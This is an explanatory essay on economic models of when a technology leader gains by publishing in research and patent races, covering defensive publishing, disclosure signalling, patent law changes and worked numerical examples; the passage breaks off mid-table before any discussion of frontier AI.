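# When a Technology Leader Gains by Publishing: Economic Models of Disclosure in Research Races, and How Far They Fit Frontier AI

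## What a leader decides when it decides to publish

In a research race, competitors such as companies or states work toward the same innovation, and the first to reach it takes most or all of the prize, which can be a patent, monopoly profits or a military advantage. The competitor that has made more progress is the leader, and the one that has made less is the follower. Much of the economics of these races concerns how much firms spend on research. A smaller part concerns whether a leader should publish its intermediate results or keep them secret. Publishing usually helps the follower catch up, but economists have found conditions under which the leader still gains from it.

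### How economists model a race

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) set out a framework that many later economists adopted. Each firm chooses how much to invest, which sets its average rate of success, but the timing is random. A firm with a rate of 0.5 a year succeeds after two years on average, but it may succeed next week or wait ten years, and the time it has already spent doesn't change its chance of succeeding in the next year. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Each firm's chance of being first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates, so a firm with a rate of 3 wins 60% of the time against a firm with a rate of 2. If the slower firm quits, the faster one is certain to win eventually. Loury also showed that extra competitors lower each firm's expected profit but make the first success come sooner on average.

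This model does not allow for partial progress, so economists divide the race into stages to describe a leader who has made progress but not yet won. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, use the example of a fighter jet manufacturer that must develop a new engine before it can work on the aircraft. The engine is an intermediate result, which brings a competitor closer to the final innovation but has little value by itself.

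Suppose that two firms succeed at the same rate in both stages of a race, and that only the leader has solved the first. The follower can win only if it solves the first stage before the leader solves the second, which happens half the time, and then wins the even race to solve the second, which also happens half the time. The follower's chance of winning is therefore 25% and the leader's is 75%. If the leader publishes its solution and the follower can use it at once, both firms are working on the second stage and the leader's chance drops to 50%.

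### Why secrecy is the default

The leader loses those 25 percentage points to a spillover, the part of one competitor's knowledge that another can use without paying. Economists often write it as a share *s* between 0 (the rival can use nothing) and 1 (everything). Firms that fear spillovers can keep their knowledge secret, and two large surveys of American manufacturers indicate how much they rely on secrecy.

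In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business to rate six ways of protecting an innovation on a scale from 1 to 7. For new production processes, secrecy scored 4.31 and patents against copying scored 3.52, both below lead time over competitors, at 5.11. For new products, secrecy scored lowest of the six, at 3.57. Levin and colleagues explained that a firm wants customers to see and buy a new product, which lets competitors buy and study it too, whereas a process can stay inside the factory.

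Secrecy did much better a decade later. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) surveyed research laboratories in 1994, asking what share of innovations each method had effectively protected, and received 1,478 replies. For products, secrecy and lead time tied for first place, at just over half of innovations each. For processes, secrecy was clearly first. Patents came last among the major methods for both. Of the 33 industries covered by both surveys, secrecy ranked first or second for products in none in the earlier survey and in 24 in 1994. Cohen and colleagues did not know what had caused the rise. One chemical company executive wondered, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?", and 24% of respondents named disclosure as the main reason for not patenting their most recent unpatented invention.

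Firms put secrecy at or near the top of their methods in the 1994 survey but not in the earlier one. Economists often cite both surveys as evidence that firms rank it that highly, and *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) does so too. Firms rated lead time highly in both surveys, and a leader risks its lead time when it publishes. Both surveys concern innovations that a firm could patent, sell or use. A firm with only an intermediate result has no product to sell and often nothing it can patent, so secrecy probably matters more to it than these ratings suggest.

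### What a publication can carry

A scientific paper and a press release can announce the same advance but give rivals very different information. A leader loses most by giving away enabling knowledge, the information that lets a rival reproduce the advance. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, measure this knowledge by its effect on a rival's production cost. A firm that has found a cheaper process can reveal enough to lower a rival's cost, and the more it reveals, the closer the rival's cost gets to the firm's own.

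A publication can also reveal the mere fact that something works. In Song and Zhao's model, neither firm knows at the start whether anyone can solve the first stage, but both know after a single announcement. A publication can also provide evidence of how far ahead the author is, which matters to a follower deciding whether to go on. Finally, it can have a legal effect by adding to the prior art, everything publicly known before a patent application. Patent examiners compare an invention with the prior art to judge whether it is new and non-obvious.

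A leader can often release one of these without the others. The legal scholar Michael Burstein described how in *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* (Texas Law Review, 2012). He addressed an old puzzle about selling ideas: a buyer cannot value an idea without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. Small biotechnology companies get around this in steps when they look for a large partner to develop a drug. They first tell several possible partners about the disease, the biological target and some early test results. After signing a confidentiality agreement, they show more data on how well the compound works. They usually reveal the chemical structure only when negotiating the final contract. Software founders do much the same with investors, who hear what a program does long before they see its code. Burstein pictures the information as a set of circles, with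 the core asset in the middle and information *about* the asset around it.

Angenendt and Ganglmair credit Burstein with the idea of revealing the "what" without the "how" and apply it to public announcements. One of their examples is a 2015 press release in which the Canadian company PyroGenesis said it had filed a provisional patent on a one-step process for making high-purity silicon with a plasma arc. Competitors learned what the company could do but not how, although the mention of a plasma arc gave them a direction to look in. Such leaks are hard to avoid. Burstein concedes that even information far from the core conveys something about it, and a competitor that learns what a drug company is working on may find a similar molecule that the patent does not cover. A leader that publishes to the whole world also lacks the confidentiality agreements that the biotechnology companies in the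 example could rely on.

### A condition for publishing

Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, described one gain that could make up for what a leader in a patent race loses by publishing. A leader that publishes before it has a patent helps the follower and may narrow the patent it hopes to obtain. But the follower may also decide to stop investing, which economists call exit, either because the patent is now worth less or because the publication shows how far behind it is.

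One inequality captures this trade-off. Let *v* be the value of the prize to the leader, *p* the leader's chance of winning against a rival that stays in the race, and *q* the chance that the rival exits once the leader has published. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after publishing. Assume that the leader's costs are the same either way, that a leader left alone is sure to win, and that the rival would stay if the leader kept quiet. A silent leader can then expect *p*₀·*v*₀. A leader that publishes wins the whole prize if the rival exits and has to race for it otherwise. Publishing pays if

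*q*·*v*₁ + (1 − *q*)·*p*₁·*v*₁ > *p*₀·*v*₀

In the two-stage example, *p*₀ is 0.75 and *p*₁ is 0.5. If publishing does not reduce the prize, the leader gains from it only when the rival is more likely than not to exit. If publishing reduces the prize by a tenth, the chance of exit must exceed two in three. If it reduces the prize by a quarter or more, the leader cannot gain even when the rival is certain to exit, because winning the smaller prize for sure is worth no more than a 75% chance of the full prize. A leader that is already 95% sure to win can gain at most 5% of the prize from a rival's exit.

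The same example shows why it matters what the leader publishes and how. Let the spillover *s* be the chance that the publication lets the follower complete the first stage at once. If the prize is unchanged, the condition reduces to *q* > *s*/(1 + *s*). The chance of exit must exceed 50% for a full technical paper (*s* = 1), but only 20% for an announcement with a few hints (*s* = 0.25).

Exit is not the only way to satisfy the condition. Lichtman and colleagues note that a leader can benefit even if the follower stays in the race but tries less hard, which raises *p*₁ instead of *q*. The mechanisms that economists have studied act on different terms:

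| What the publication does | Effect in the condition |
|---|---|
| Blocks a rival's patent | *v*₁ falls if the leader's own patent narrows too, but a leader that loses the race may still use what it published |
| Reveals a lead so that the rival gives up | *q* rises |
| Shows the rival that the problem is solvable | *q* stays low and *p*₁ falls |
| Reveals only part of an advance | *p*₁ falls less, and *q* changes with what the rival infers about the rest |
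| Turns the rival toward other work | *p*₁ rises |
| Wins users for an openly released product | *v*₁ rises |

The condition leaves out some gains from publishing. It assumes the loser gets nothing, so it omits the value of staying free to use an invention that nobody can patent any longer. It also omits the extra value of winning sooner, any change in the leader's spending once a rival has dropped out, and any reward for the publication itself. In Song and Zhao's model, the first firm to disclose the intermediate result receives a payment, which alone can make early disclosure worthwhile. Angenendt and Ganglmair note that a firm may also want to impress audiences such as investors, customers and partners in licence negotiations, and Anton and Yao add that a firm often has to disclose something to attract an ally or investment. A leader may publish for any of these reasons even when the race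 alone would favour secrecy.

### What rivals infer, including from silence

The chance that the follower exits depends on what it believes about the leader, and an announcement that anyone could make would not change those beliefs. A publication signals something hidden about the leader if a competitor in a different position would not gain from publishing the same thing. Enabling knowledge is harder to fake than a bare claim of success, since a firm cannot reveal a working method it does not have. Angenendt and Ganglmair set aside the problem of false claims by assuming that only a leader that has the new technology can announce it.

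Followers also learn from what a leader does not publish. To work out what they learn, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each competitor, such that none could do better by changing only its own. In equilibrium, competitors know one another's strategies and draw correct conclusions from what they see. They may still be wrong about facts they cannot see, but they are not systematically fooled.

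Suppose a follower thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader has a new technology, and leaders announce such technologies 80% of the time. If the follower hears nothing, it should lower its estimate to about 17%. Silence would lower the estimate to zero if leaders always announced, and leave it at 50% if they never did.

A rival's silence can also be evidence about whether a problem is solvable. Suppose, in Song and Zhao's setting, that a firm initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the first stage is solvable, and that if it is, each firm would take two years on average to solve it. After two years without success, a firm with no information about its rival should lower that probability to 27%. If it knows that its rival would have published a solution immediately, and nothing has been published, the probability is 12%. If the rival would have hidden a first-stage solution and published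 only the finished innovation, its silence is weaker evidence, and the probability is 21%, assuming the second stage also takes two years on average.

Keeping quiet can therefore hurt the leader. Where followers expect leaders to announce their successes, a silent leader looks weak. A follower that was holding back only because it feared the leader will then invest more, which lowers *p*₀ and makes publishing more attractive by comparison.

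Whether looking strong helps a leader depends on whether the competitors' actions are strategic substitutes, where a rival does less when it expects the leader to do more, or strategic complements, where the rival does more. In Anton and Yao's model, firms choose how much to produce, and their outputs are substitutes. The follower cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit it expects from the leader, so a leader with low costs wants the follower to know about them. When firms compete on price, their actions are usually complements. A follower that learns of the leader's low costs expects low prices and cuts its own, which hurts the leader. According to Angenendt and Ganglmair, the classic result is that firms disclose such advantages under substitutes and hide them under complements.

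In Loury's model of a research race, a firm that is slower than its rivals combined spends less on research when they speed up, while a firm well ahead of them spends more. News that the leader is moving faster than expected should therefore make a slower follower cut back, at least if the follower already knows that the problem can be solved, as the model assumes.

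## Publishing to stop a rival from patenting

When the prize in a research race is a patent, a publication can change who wins even if the rival learns nothing from it. Once an invention is public, nobody else can patent it or an obvious extension of it. Publishing to block others' patents is called defensive publishing. The firm stays free to use the invention but usually gives up the chance to keep others from using it. Legal scholars and economists disagree about whether leaders or followers have more reason to publish defensively, and part of the disagreement depends on details of patent law.

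### How a publication defeats a patent

To be patented, an invention must pass two tests against the prior art. It fails one of them, novelty, if a single earlier document describes every element of it in enough detail for a skilled person to make it. Followers can rarely use this test to block a leader's patent, because a follower that could write such a document could usually apply for the patent itself.

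An invention cannot be patented if a skilled person who knew the prior art would have found it obvious. In judging obviousness, examiners can combine several documents if a skilled person would have had some reason to combine them. A publication can therefore block a patent on an invention it does not describe, by reducing how far that invention appears to advance on the prior art. Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or Perish*, gives the example of two firms designing computer chips. One firm's chip is 10% faster than the best on the market, which is enough for a patent. The other firm's design is only 5% faster, which is not. If the second firm publishes its design, the first firm's chip is only about 5% faster than the prior art and can no longer be patented. In less extreme cases, the first firm still gets a patent but with narrower claims.

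A document counts as prior art if the public could have read it, whether or not anyone did. An American court accepted as prior art a doctoral thesis that a German library had indexed. *Defensive Publishing* (Henkel and Pangerl, 2008) describes a European case involving an insert in a small-ads newspaper from the suburbs of Copenhagen. A firm can therefore create prior art without its rivals learning much from it.

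Publishing can also backfire by strengthening the leader's case for a patent. American courts treat other firms' failed attempts as strong evidence that an invention was not obvious. Lichtman and colleagues point out that a follower gives the leader this evidence if it publishes partial results and then keeps struggling.

Publishing can also prevent a firm from patenting its own invention. In the United States, a firm that publishes its invention has one year to file for a patent. Many other countries allow no grace period, so a leader that publishes before filing may immediately lose the ability to patent there.

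### The change in American law

The United States used to award a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else filed sooner. Priority depended on the date of conception, when the inventor had a definite idea of the complete invention, and laboratory notebooks could prove that date. An inventor who had conceived an invention and was working on it diligently could still patent it after a rival published, by filing within a year of the publication. Publishing to block a leader in this position often only prompted it to file.

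The America Invents Act of 2011 changed this for applications filed from 16 March 2013. The patent now goes to the first inventor to file. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) illustrates the difference with two biologists. Biologist A makes a discovery on 1 January and records it in a notebook. Biologist B makes the same discovery on 1 March and files on 10 April, a month before A does. A would get the patent under the old law, but B gets it under the new one.

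Suppose a third laboratory had published the discovery on 1 February. Under the old law, A would still have secured the patent because of the notebook. Under the new law, the publication defeats both applications because it appeared before either biologist had filed. Followers can therefore block a leader by publishing at any time before it files. Under the old law, they had to publish before the leader conceived the invention or more than a year before it filed. Parchomovsky predicted in 2000 that switching to a first-to-file rule would help firms that publish to block a rival's patent.

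### Whether the follower gains

Parchomovsky argued that defensive publishing is mainly a tool for the firm that is behind, and used a dice game to estimate its value. Two firms can each roll up to twice, paying $1 per roll. Each roll yields either 1 or 4 points of technical progress. A patent requires at least 6 points more than the prior art, so a firm needs two 4s to get one. The patent is worth $20 to its owner and leaves the other firm with nothing. The stronger firm rolls a 4 two-thirds of the time, and the weaker firm does so half the time.

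If neither firm can publish, the stronger one has an expected profit of $6.11 and the weaker one $2.39. Now suppose a firm can publish its results when its rival is about to patent. A firm with 5 points cannot get a patent, but if it publishes, a rival with 8 points is only 3 points ahead of the prior art, so neither firm gets a patent. They share the market and earn $8 each. The option to publish raises the weaker firm's expected profit by almost 5%, to $2.50, and lowers the stronger firm's by over 30%, to $4.16. Total research spending also rises, because a firm that rolls a 1 now has a reason to roll again if its rival has rolled a 4.

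The weaker firm's gain depends heavily on the assumed $8. Parchomovsky concedes that once the results are public, any other company can use them, so the two firms may earn much less. If each earned less than about $7.67, the weaker firm would be worse off than in the game without publishing, because the stronger firm can also publish to block the weaker firm's patents. A firm that has already lost the race would still publish, since it would otherwise earn nothing.

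Lichtman and colleagues replied that followers would rarely find the strategy worthwhile. In their model, a follower that publishes can earn something from the part of the technology that nobody can patent any longer, but it also reduces the value of a patent that it might have won itself. Publishing is worthwhile only if the expected earnings exceed the follower's chance of winning multiplied by the loss in the patent's value. For example, if publishing reduces a patent's value from 100 to 70, a follower with a 20% chance of winning must expect to earn more than 6 from the unpatentable part, and a follower with a 40% chance must expect more than 12. Lichtman and colleagues expected such earnings to be modest, because publishing lets everyone else enter the same market.

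By this reasoning, a follower should be most willing to publish when it has almost no chance of winning, for example because the leader has already conceived the invention. Under the law of the time, however, publishing was least likely to work at that point, because the leader still had a year to file. Publishing earlier in the race could block the leader, but it would also damage a patent that the follower still had a real chance of winning.

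This argument was good in 2000 but is weaker now, because since 2013 a follower that has lost the race to invent can block the leader's patent by publishing before the leader files. The follower has little to lose by doing so.

### When the leader gains by damaging its own patent

Lichtman and colleagues found it more plausible that a leader would publish. In their first example, two firms would each have to spend 35 to stay in a race for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the follower 40%, so both expect a profit and both stay. The leader then publishes some of its results, which helps the follower and moves the chances to 55% and 45%. The publication also creates prior art that may narrow the eventual patent, so the patent's expected value falls to 70. The follower's chance of winning is now worth 31.5, less than the 35 it would have to spend, so it exits.

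| | Before publishing | After, if the follower stays | After, if the follower exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the patent | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 60% | 55% | 100% |
| Leader's expected profit | 25 | 3.5 | 35 |
| Follower's expected profit | 5 | −3.5 | 0 |

The leader gains 10 if the follower exits and loses 21.5 if it stays. Putting these numbers into the condition for publishing from the previous section gives

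70*q* + 38.5(1 − *q*) > 60

so the chance of exit, *q*, must exceed about 0.68. In the example exit is certain, but only because both firms' costs are known exactly. A follower that needed to spend 31 instead of 35 would still expect a small profit and would stay. A leader that cannot see its rival's budget has to be fairly confident before it publishes.

The patent's value after publication also has to fall within a narrow range. With winning chances of 55% and 45%, it must drop below about 78 for the follower to exit, but stay above 60 for the leader to come out ahead. If the follower doesn't exit, the leader has helped a rival that is still in the race. The range is wider if the leader can also profit from the part of the technology it has made unpatentable, which Lichtman and colleagues include in their formal model but not in this example. A publication can also drive out a follower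 by correcting its overestimate of its own chances, as in their second example.

Parchomovsky had suggested a different reason for a leader to publish. A leader that fears a follower's publication could publish first and then file for its patent within the one-year grace period. Lichtman and colleagues called this an error because, under the law of the time, the leader's publication would not have cancelled the effect of the follower's, and would only have set a one-year deadline for the leader's own application.

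### Publishing to make the race longer

A race can continue after a publication raises the standard for a patent, but the firms may have to invent something better. Bar (2006), in *Defensive Publications in an R&D Race*, modelled a race with many stages in which firms can publish their findings along the way. A firm publishes when it is behind and its rival is close to winning. Publishing moves both firms further from a patent and gives the follower more time to catch up.

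A delay that affects both firms equally can help the one behind. Suppose a patent requires ten steps beyond the prior art, the leader has taken nine and the follower five, and each firm is equally likely to take the next step. The follower wins only if it takes the next five steps in a row, which happens about 3% of the time. If the follower publishes its five steps, and the leader already knew them, the leader needs six more steps and the follower ten. The follower is still four steps behind, but its chance of winning rises to about 15%.

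Delay can also help a stronger firm. In Bar's model, differences between the firms add reasons to publish, such as protecting profits from an earlier patent and raising a strong firm's chance of winning. Suppose that two firms are each one step from a patent and that the stronger one is always 60% likely to take the next step. Its chance of winning is 60%, but if a publication puts both firms six steps away, that chance rises to about 75%, because luck matters less in a longer race. A firm that is ahead only by luck doesn't get this benefit from delay.

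Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, added that a longer race also costs more. A follower may not want to pay for it, so a leader can publish to discourage the follower from investing heavily. In the condition for publishing, the leader accepts a delay in exchange for a higher *q* or *p*₁. The argument holds only if the leader can bear the extra cost better than the follower can. Baker and Mezzetti published a later version of this work in 2005.

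### When the leader already has an invention

A leader that has finished one invention may worry about what a rival will invent next. *Knowledge Disclosure as Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Ponce, 2007) models an innovator that decides how much to reveal about its invention and a rival that then decides how hard to work on a related one. Revealing more adds to the prior art, so the rival is less likely to get a patent if it succeeds (the legal effect). It also makes the rival's research cheaper (the knowledge effect).

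Let *H* be the innovator's profit if only it has the better technology, *M* its profit if both firms can use such technology, and *L* its profit if the rival patents a competing invention and shuts it out. *H* is the largest and *L* the smallest. If the rival succeeds with probability *f* and then gets a patent with probability *g*, the innovator's expected profit is

(1 − *f*)·*H* + *f*·[*g*·*L* + (1 − *g*)·*M*]

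Publishing lowers *g*, which helps the innovator. It may raise or lower *f*, because it makes the rival's research cheaper but a patent less likely. Suppose that *H*, *M* and *L* are 100, 50 and 20, and that if the innovator doesn't publish, the rival has a 40% chance of success and a 50% chance of a patent if it succeeds. The innovator's expected payoff is then 74. If publishing cuts the chance of a patent to 10%, the innovator gains by publishing as long as the rival's chance of success stays below about 49%.

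When the legal effect is stronger, publishing both discourages the rival's research and makes a patent less likely, so the innovator reveals everything it can. When the knowledge effect is stronger, the innovator has to balance the two effects. Ponce found that it reveals more when *M* is further above *L*, since it then has more to gain from blocking the patent. A larger advantage from being the only firm with the technology, *H* − *M*, can increase or reduce disclosure. It gives the innovator more reason to keep its secret, but it also makes the rival work harder for a patent, which the innovator then has more reason to block. The innovator chooses secrecy if the knowledge effect is large enough.

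Ponce thought the knowledge effect was probably large and the legal effect small in software, semiconductors and biotechnology. If so, publishing to block patents would be least attractive in fields where inventors learn most from one another. The model does not allow for an innovator who is also working on the next invention. Ponce conjectured, but did not prove, that adding this would leave the main results unchanged.

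### Paying a rival not to publish

Publishing to block a patent reduces the two firms' combined earnings, so they have a reason to make a private deal. In Parchomovsky's game, a patent is worth $20, but the firms earn only $16 between them if one publishes. The follower could threaten to publish and accept $10 from the leader not to, leaving each firm $2 better off than if the follower had published.

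Parchomovsky doubted that such deals would happen often. A leader that paid one rival might attract threats from many others and be unable to tell which were real. The old puzzle about selling ideas might also prevent a deal, because the follower has to show the leader its results. Lichtman and colleagues answered that the puzzle does not apply here, because the follower was going to publish anyway and loses nothing by showing the leader the finished article. But they saw other obstacles. The follower has to convince the leader that it would publish if the talks failed, and do so quickly, because the leader may file for a patent in the meantime. A deal between competitors may also break antitrust law.

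A leader that only wants to show rivals that it is far ahead can avoid creating prior art by demonstrating its technology to them in confidence, provided that it knows who they are. If it wants to make the race less attractive by shrinking the patent, a private agreement is unlikely to have the same effect as publishing. The firms would have to specify what research the follower must give up on a technology that does not yet exist, and the leader would have to check that the follower complied. Private payments to rivals also make a race more profitable, which may attract new competitors hoping to be paid off.

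Some firms do seem to bargain with prior art, but at a later stage. Henkel and Pangerl heard of inventors who published where nobody would look, such as an unsuitable journal in the Kyrgyz language. If a competitor later patented the same invention, the inventor could produce the document and negotiate privately. A European Patent Office employee thought such deals might explain many of the cases in which a firm challenged a patent and then withdrew the challenge. But most interviewees doubted that a hidden publication would hold up in court, and only two said they had used one.

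### What firms do in practice

Henkel and Pangerl conducted 56 interviews in 2005 and 2006, 44 of them with patent professionals at 37 companies. Most of the companies were German, and they included all but one of the technology-based firms in Germany's main stock index. Of the 37 companies, 26 (70%) published defensively at least sometimes. Among those that gave figures, the share of inventions published this way ranged from under 1% to 35%, with a median between 6% and 10%. Henkel and Pangerl hand-picked some of the companies, so these shares may not hold for industry in general.

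The companies mostly wanted to go on using inventions that were not worth the cost of a patent. They were also inclined to publish when they were unsure whether an invention was patentable. If a firm is very likely to get a patent, it can apply for one. If a patent is very unlikely, a competitor probably can't get one either, so the firm can keep the invention secret. Between these extremes, publishing is a cheap way to remove the risk that a competitor will patent the invention. Twelve companies used specialised internet services, and two posted inventions on a notice board at the factory gate. Eleven filed cheap national patent applications so that the patent office would publish them, with no intention of pursuing the patents.

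Henkel and Pangerl asked 36 of the company interviewees whether a follower might publish to catch up in a patent race, as theorists had proposed. None knew of a case, and 26 dismissed the idea. The most common objection was that companies do not know how far along their competitors are. The next was that a follower with a publishable result would rather patent it. This is strong evidence against the idea that followers routinely time their publications to stop a leader at the last moment. It is weaker evidence about leaders, because the question was about followers, and a leader could still inform a rival that does not know its position in the race.

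IBM, a leading firm, ran the best-documented programme. It began its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin* in 1958 to publish inventions it had chosen not to patent. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings (2012), in *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, counted 119 disclosures in the first year, compared with 378 inventions filed for patents. Disclosures peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when IBM was patenting only one in five of the inventions its researchers reported.

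Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings offered a simpler explanation for the IBM evidence that Baker and colleagues had presented in support of their theory of longer races. A 1956 antitrust settlement obliged IBM to license its patents to anyone who asked, so a patent no longer gave it exclusive use of an invention. It still had to stop others from patenting what it was using, and publishing was a cheap way to do that. IBM's disclosures rose further after the government brought another antitrust case in 1969, and fell in the 1990s after the cases had ended. IBM then began to enforce its patents, and its licensing revenue grew from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion in 2000.

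The antitrust explanation fits the timing better than one based on particular races, and interviews with former IBM research directors supported it. But IBM also gave its researchers a third as much credit for a disclosure as for a patent and none for a scientific paper, which must have encouraged disclosures, and it revised its incentives around the time the programme shrank. With only one company, it is hard to separate the effect of antitrust from that of incentives. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings also note that firms increasingly publish defensively without giving their names, which still creates prior art but doesn't let rivals see who is ahead.

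The change in American law allowed a more direct test. Valentine and colleagues compared the scientific publications of 821 listed companies in 2008–2010 with those in 2013–2015. They classed a company as lagging in a technology if that technology made up an unusually small share of its patents compared with other companies active in the same field. After the reform, companies' publications related to the technologies in which they lagged rose by 2.5% relative to their publications related to other technologies and to the publications of competitors that were not lagging. The companies also filed fewer patents in the fields where they lagged, and competitors in those fields had more applications rejected for lack of novelty or for obviousness.

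The increase was larger among companies with high debts, which could less easily afford to speed up their patenting, and in fields where inventors often changed employers, which would help a company judge its position. It was smaller among companies that relied on foreign patents, for which the American reform mattered less. These patterns are consistent with followers publishing to block patents. But the measure of lagging reflects how much a company specialises in a field, rather than its position in a particular race. IBM, for example, counts as lagging in aircraft technology because aircraft make up only 0.004% of its patents. A company that stopped patenting in a minor field and published its leftover results to stay free to use them would look the same in the data as a follower trying to block a rival's patent.

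The small increase is consistent with both sides of the 2000 dispute. Parchomovsky expected followers to publish, and Lichtman and colleagues expected them to publish more often if the law stopped protecting leaders that had invented first. Neither this study nor the German interviews tested whether leaders publish to shrink a patent and drive out their rivals, and IBM's history suggests a different motive.

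## Revealing a lead so that a rival gives up

A leader can sometimes drive a follower out of a race without reducing the value of the prize, if the follower is competing only because it doesn't know how far ahead the leader is or doubts that the leader will finish. Publishing can settle either question and show the follower that competing may not be worthwhile, but it usually also helps the follower compete.

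### Correcting a follower's overestimate

In Lichtman and colleagues' second example, each firm must again spend 35 to stay in a race for a patent worth 100. The leader has an 80% chance of winning and the follower 20%, so the follower should expect to lose 15 by staying. But it knows little about the leader's research and thinks its chance is 60%. It therefore expects a profit of 25 and stays.

The leader then publishes. The follower learns its true position and gains enough useful information to raise its chance of winning to 30%. The new prior art reduces the expected value of the patent to 85. The follower's chance is now worth 25.5, less than the 35 it would have to spend, so it exits.

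| | Before publishing | After, if the follower stays | After, if the follower exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the patent | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Leader's chance of winning | 80% | 70% | 100% |
| Follower's estimate of its own chance | 60% | 30% | n/a |
| Leader's expected profit | 45 | 24.5 | 50 |
| Follower's true expected profit | −15 | −9.5 | 0 |

The leader gains only 5, because the smaller patent offsets most of the benefit of being alone. The example doesn't depend on patent law. If publishing leaves the prize at 100, the follower's 30% chance is worth 30, still less than 35, so it exits anyway and the leader's expected profit rises from 45 to 65. The leader can also be less certain that the follower will exit. For publishing to be worthwhile, the chance of exit must exceed about 80% if the patent shrinks to 85, but only a third if the prize is unchanged.

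Disclosure fails to deter the follower if the prize is large enough. A follower with a 30% chance of winning can cover a cost of 35 once the prize exceeds about 117. If the prize is 150, the follower's chance is worth 45, so it stays in the race, helped by what the leader revealed. The leader's chance has fallen from 80% to 70%, an expected loss of 15. If the leader could prove its lead without helping the follower, the follower's chance would be 20%, and the leader could deter it at any prize below 175.

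The follower stays in the race if the prize is worth more than its remaining cost divided by its chance of winning after the disclosure. Money it has already spent doesn't count. If it has paid 15 of the 35, it needs only 20 more, and a prize above 67 keeps it in the race. A given lead therefore deters a rival better early on, before the rival has paid for most of its research.

The example depends on a badly mistaken follower, without explaining the mistake. The formal model of Lichtman and colleagues relies instead on ordinary uncertainty. In its two-stage race, each firm knows whether it has completed the first stage but not whether its rival has. Their Proposition 2 describes an equilibrium that exists for some values of the costs, chances and prize. In this equilibrium, both firms pay for the first stage, and any firm that completes it publishes. A firm that has not completed it exits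 if its rival publishes, and every firm still in the race pays for the second stage.

In this equilibrium, a leader that hid its success would keep its rival in the race, because the rival would take silence as a sign that the leader had failed.

The prize must be small enough that a firm that has fallen behind quits, but large enough that two level firms keep competing. Suppose the second stage costs 35, a firm that has fallen behind has a 30% chance of winning after its rival publishes, and two firms that have completed the first stage have a 50% chance each. The prize after publication must then be between 70 and about 117. Lichtman and colleagues showed that such an equilibrium can exist, but not how often real races would meet its conditions.

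### Showing a commitment to finish

In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2004) modelled a different uncertainty, in which the follower knows that the leader has an intermediate result but not how good it is or whether the leader will pay to develop it.

Each firm's intermediate result is a number *x*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which only that firm can see. The leader gets its result first, then decides whether to disclose it, at a very small cost, and whether to spend *c* on development. The follower sees anything the leader discloses but not whether it invested. The follower then gets its own result and decides whether to spend *c*.

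A firm that pays for development always produces an innovation. Its value is equally likely to lie anywhere between *x* and 1, so it averages (1 + *x*)/2. A firm that is alone in the market earns the full value. If both firms develop their results, each earns only a share *α* of its own innovation's value, so a lower *α* means fiercer competition. A firm therefore gains the remaining share, 1 − *α*, if its rival exits. Unlike in Loury's model, both firms can finish, and neither gains from finishing first. Gill notes that *α* could also be each firm's chance of winning a legal fight over a single patent, in which case it cannot exceed one half.

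Disclosure helps a follower whose result is worse than the leader's. The spillover, *s*, is the share of the gap that the follower closes. If *s* = 0.5 and the leader reveals a result of 0.6, a follower at 0.2 moves up to 0.4. A follower whose result is better than the leader's learns nothing useful.

Disclosure also shows that the leader means to continue. A leader that was about to abandon the project would have no reason to pay even a small cost to disclose its result. The follower can therefore infer that it will have to share the market, and it needs a better result of its own to make development worthwhile. If the follower thinks the leader will continue with probability *ρ*, it should continue itself only if

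*x* ≥ 2*c*/(1 − *ρ*(1 − *α*)) − 1

Disclosure raises *ρ* to 1, so the threshold rises to 2*c*/*α* − 1. If the follower were sure that the leader had quit, the threshold would be only 2*c* − 1. When the threshold is negative, the follower continues with any result.

Gill found four cases, depending on development costs and the strength of competition.

| Costs and competition | Leader | Follower |
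|---|---|---|
| Low costs: *c* ≤ *α*/2 | Always continues and never discloses | Always continues |
| Intermediate costs, weak competition: *α*/2 < *c* < *α* and *α* > ½ | Abandons poor results, discloses middling ones, and keeps the best secret unless spillovers are low | Needs a better result to continue if the leader discloses |
| Intermediate costs, strong competition: *α*/2 < *c* ≤ ½ and *α* ≤ ½ | Always continues and does not need to disclose | Exits unless its own result is good enough |
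| High costs: *c* ≥ *α* and *c* > ½ | Continues with results above 2*c* − 1 and discloses them | Always exits after a disclosure |

When costs are low, even a firm with the worst possible result can profit against a competitor. Nothing the leader reveals can then make the follower exit, so disclosure could only help the follower. When costs are high, a follower facing a committed leader would lose money even with the best possible result. The leader can then disclose safely, because no spillover, however large, would make the follower continue.

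### Why the best results stay secret

The choice is hardest for the leader when costs are intermediate and competition is weak. Take *α* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, and suppose for now that the follower always thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent leader will continue. After silence, the follower continues if its own result is at least 0.11. After a disclosure, it needs at least 0.25, counting any improvement it gets from the leader's result. The outcomes for a spillover of 0.5, ignoring the tiny cost of disclosing, are:

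| Leader's result | Chance the follower continues after silence | Chance the follower continues after disclosure | Leader's profit from continuing in silence | Leader's profit from disclosing and continuing | Leader's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 75% | −0.048 | −0.033 | Abandon the project |
| 0.2 | 89% | 75% | −0.007 | 0.010 | Disclose |
| 0.3 | 89% | 80% | 0.034 | 0.046 | Disclose |
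| 0.6 | 89% | 100% | 0.158 | 0.140 | Keep secret |

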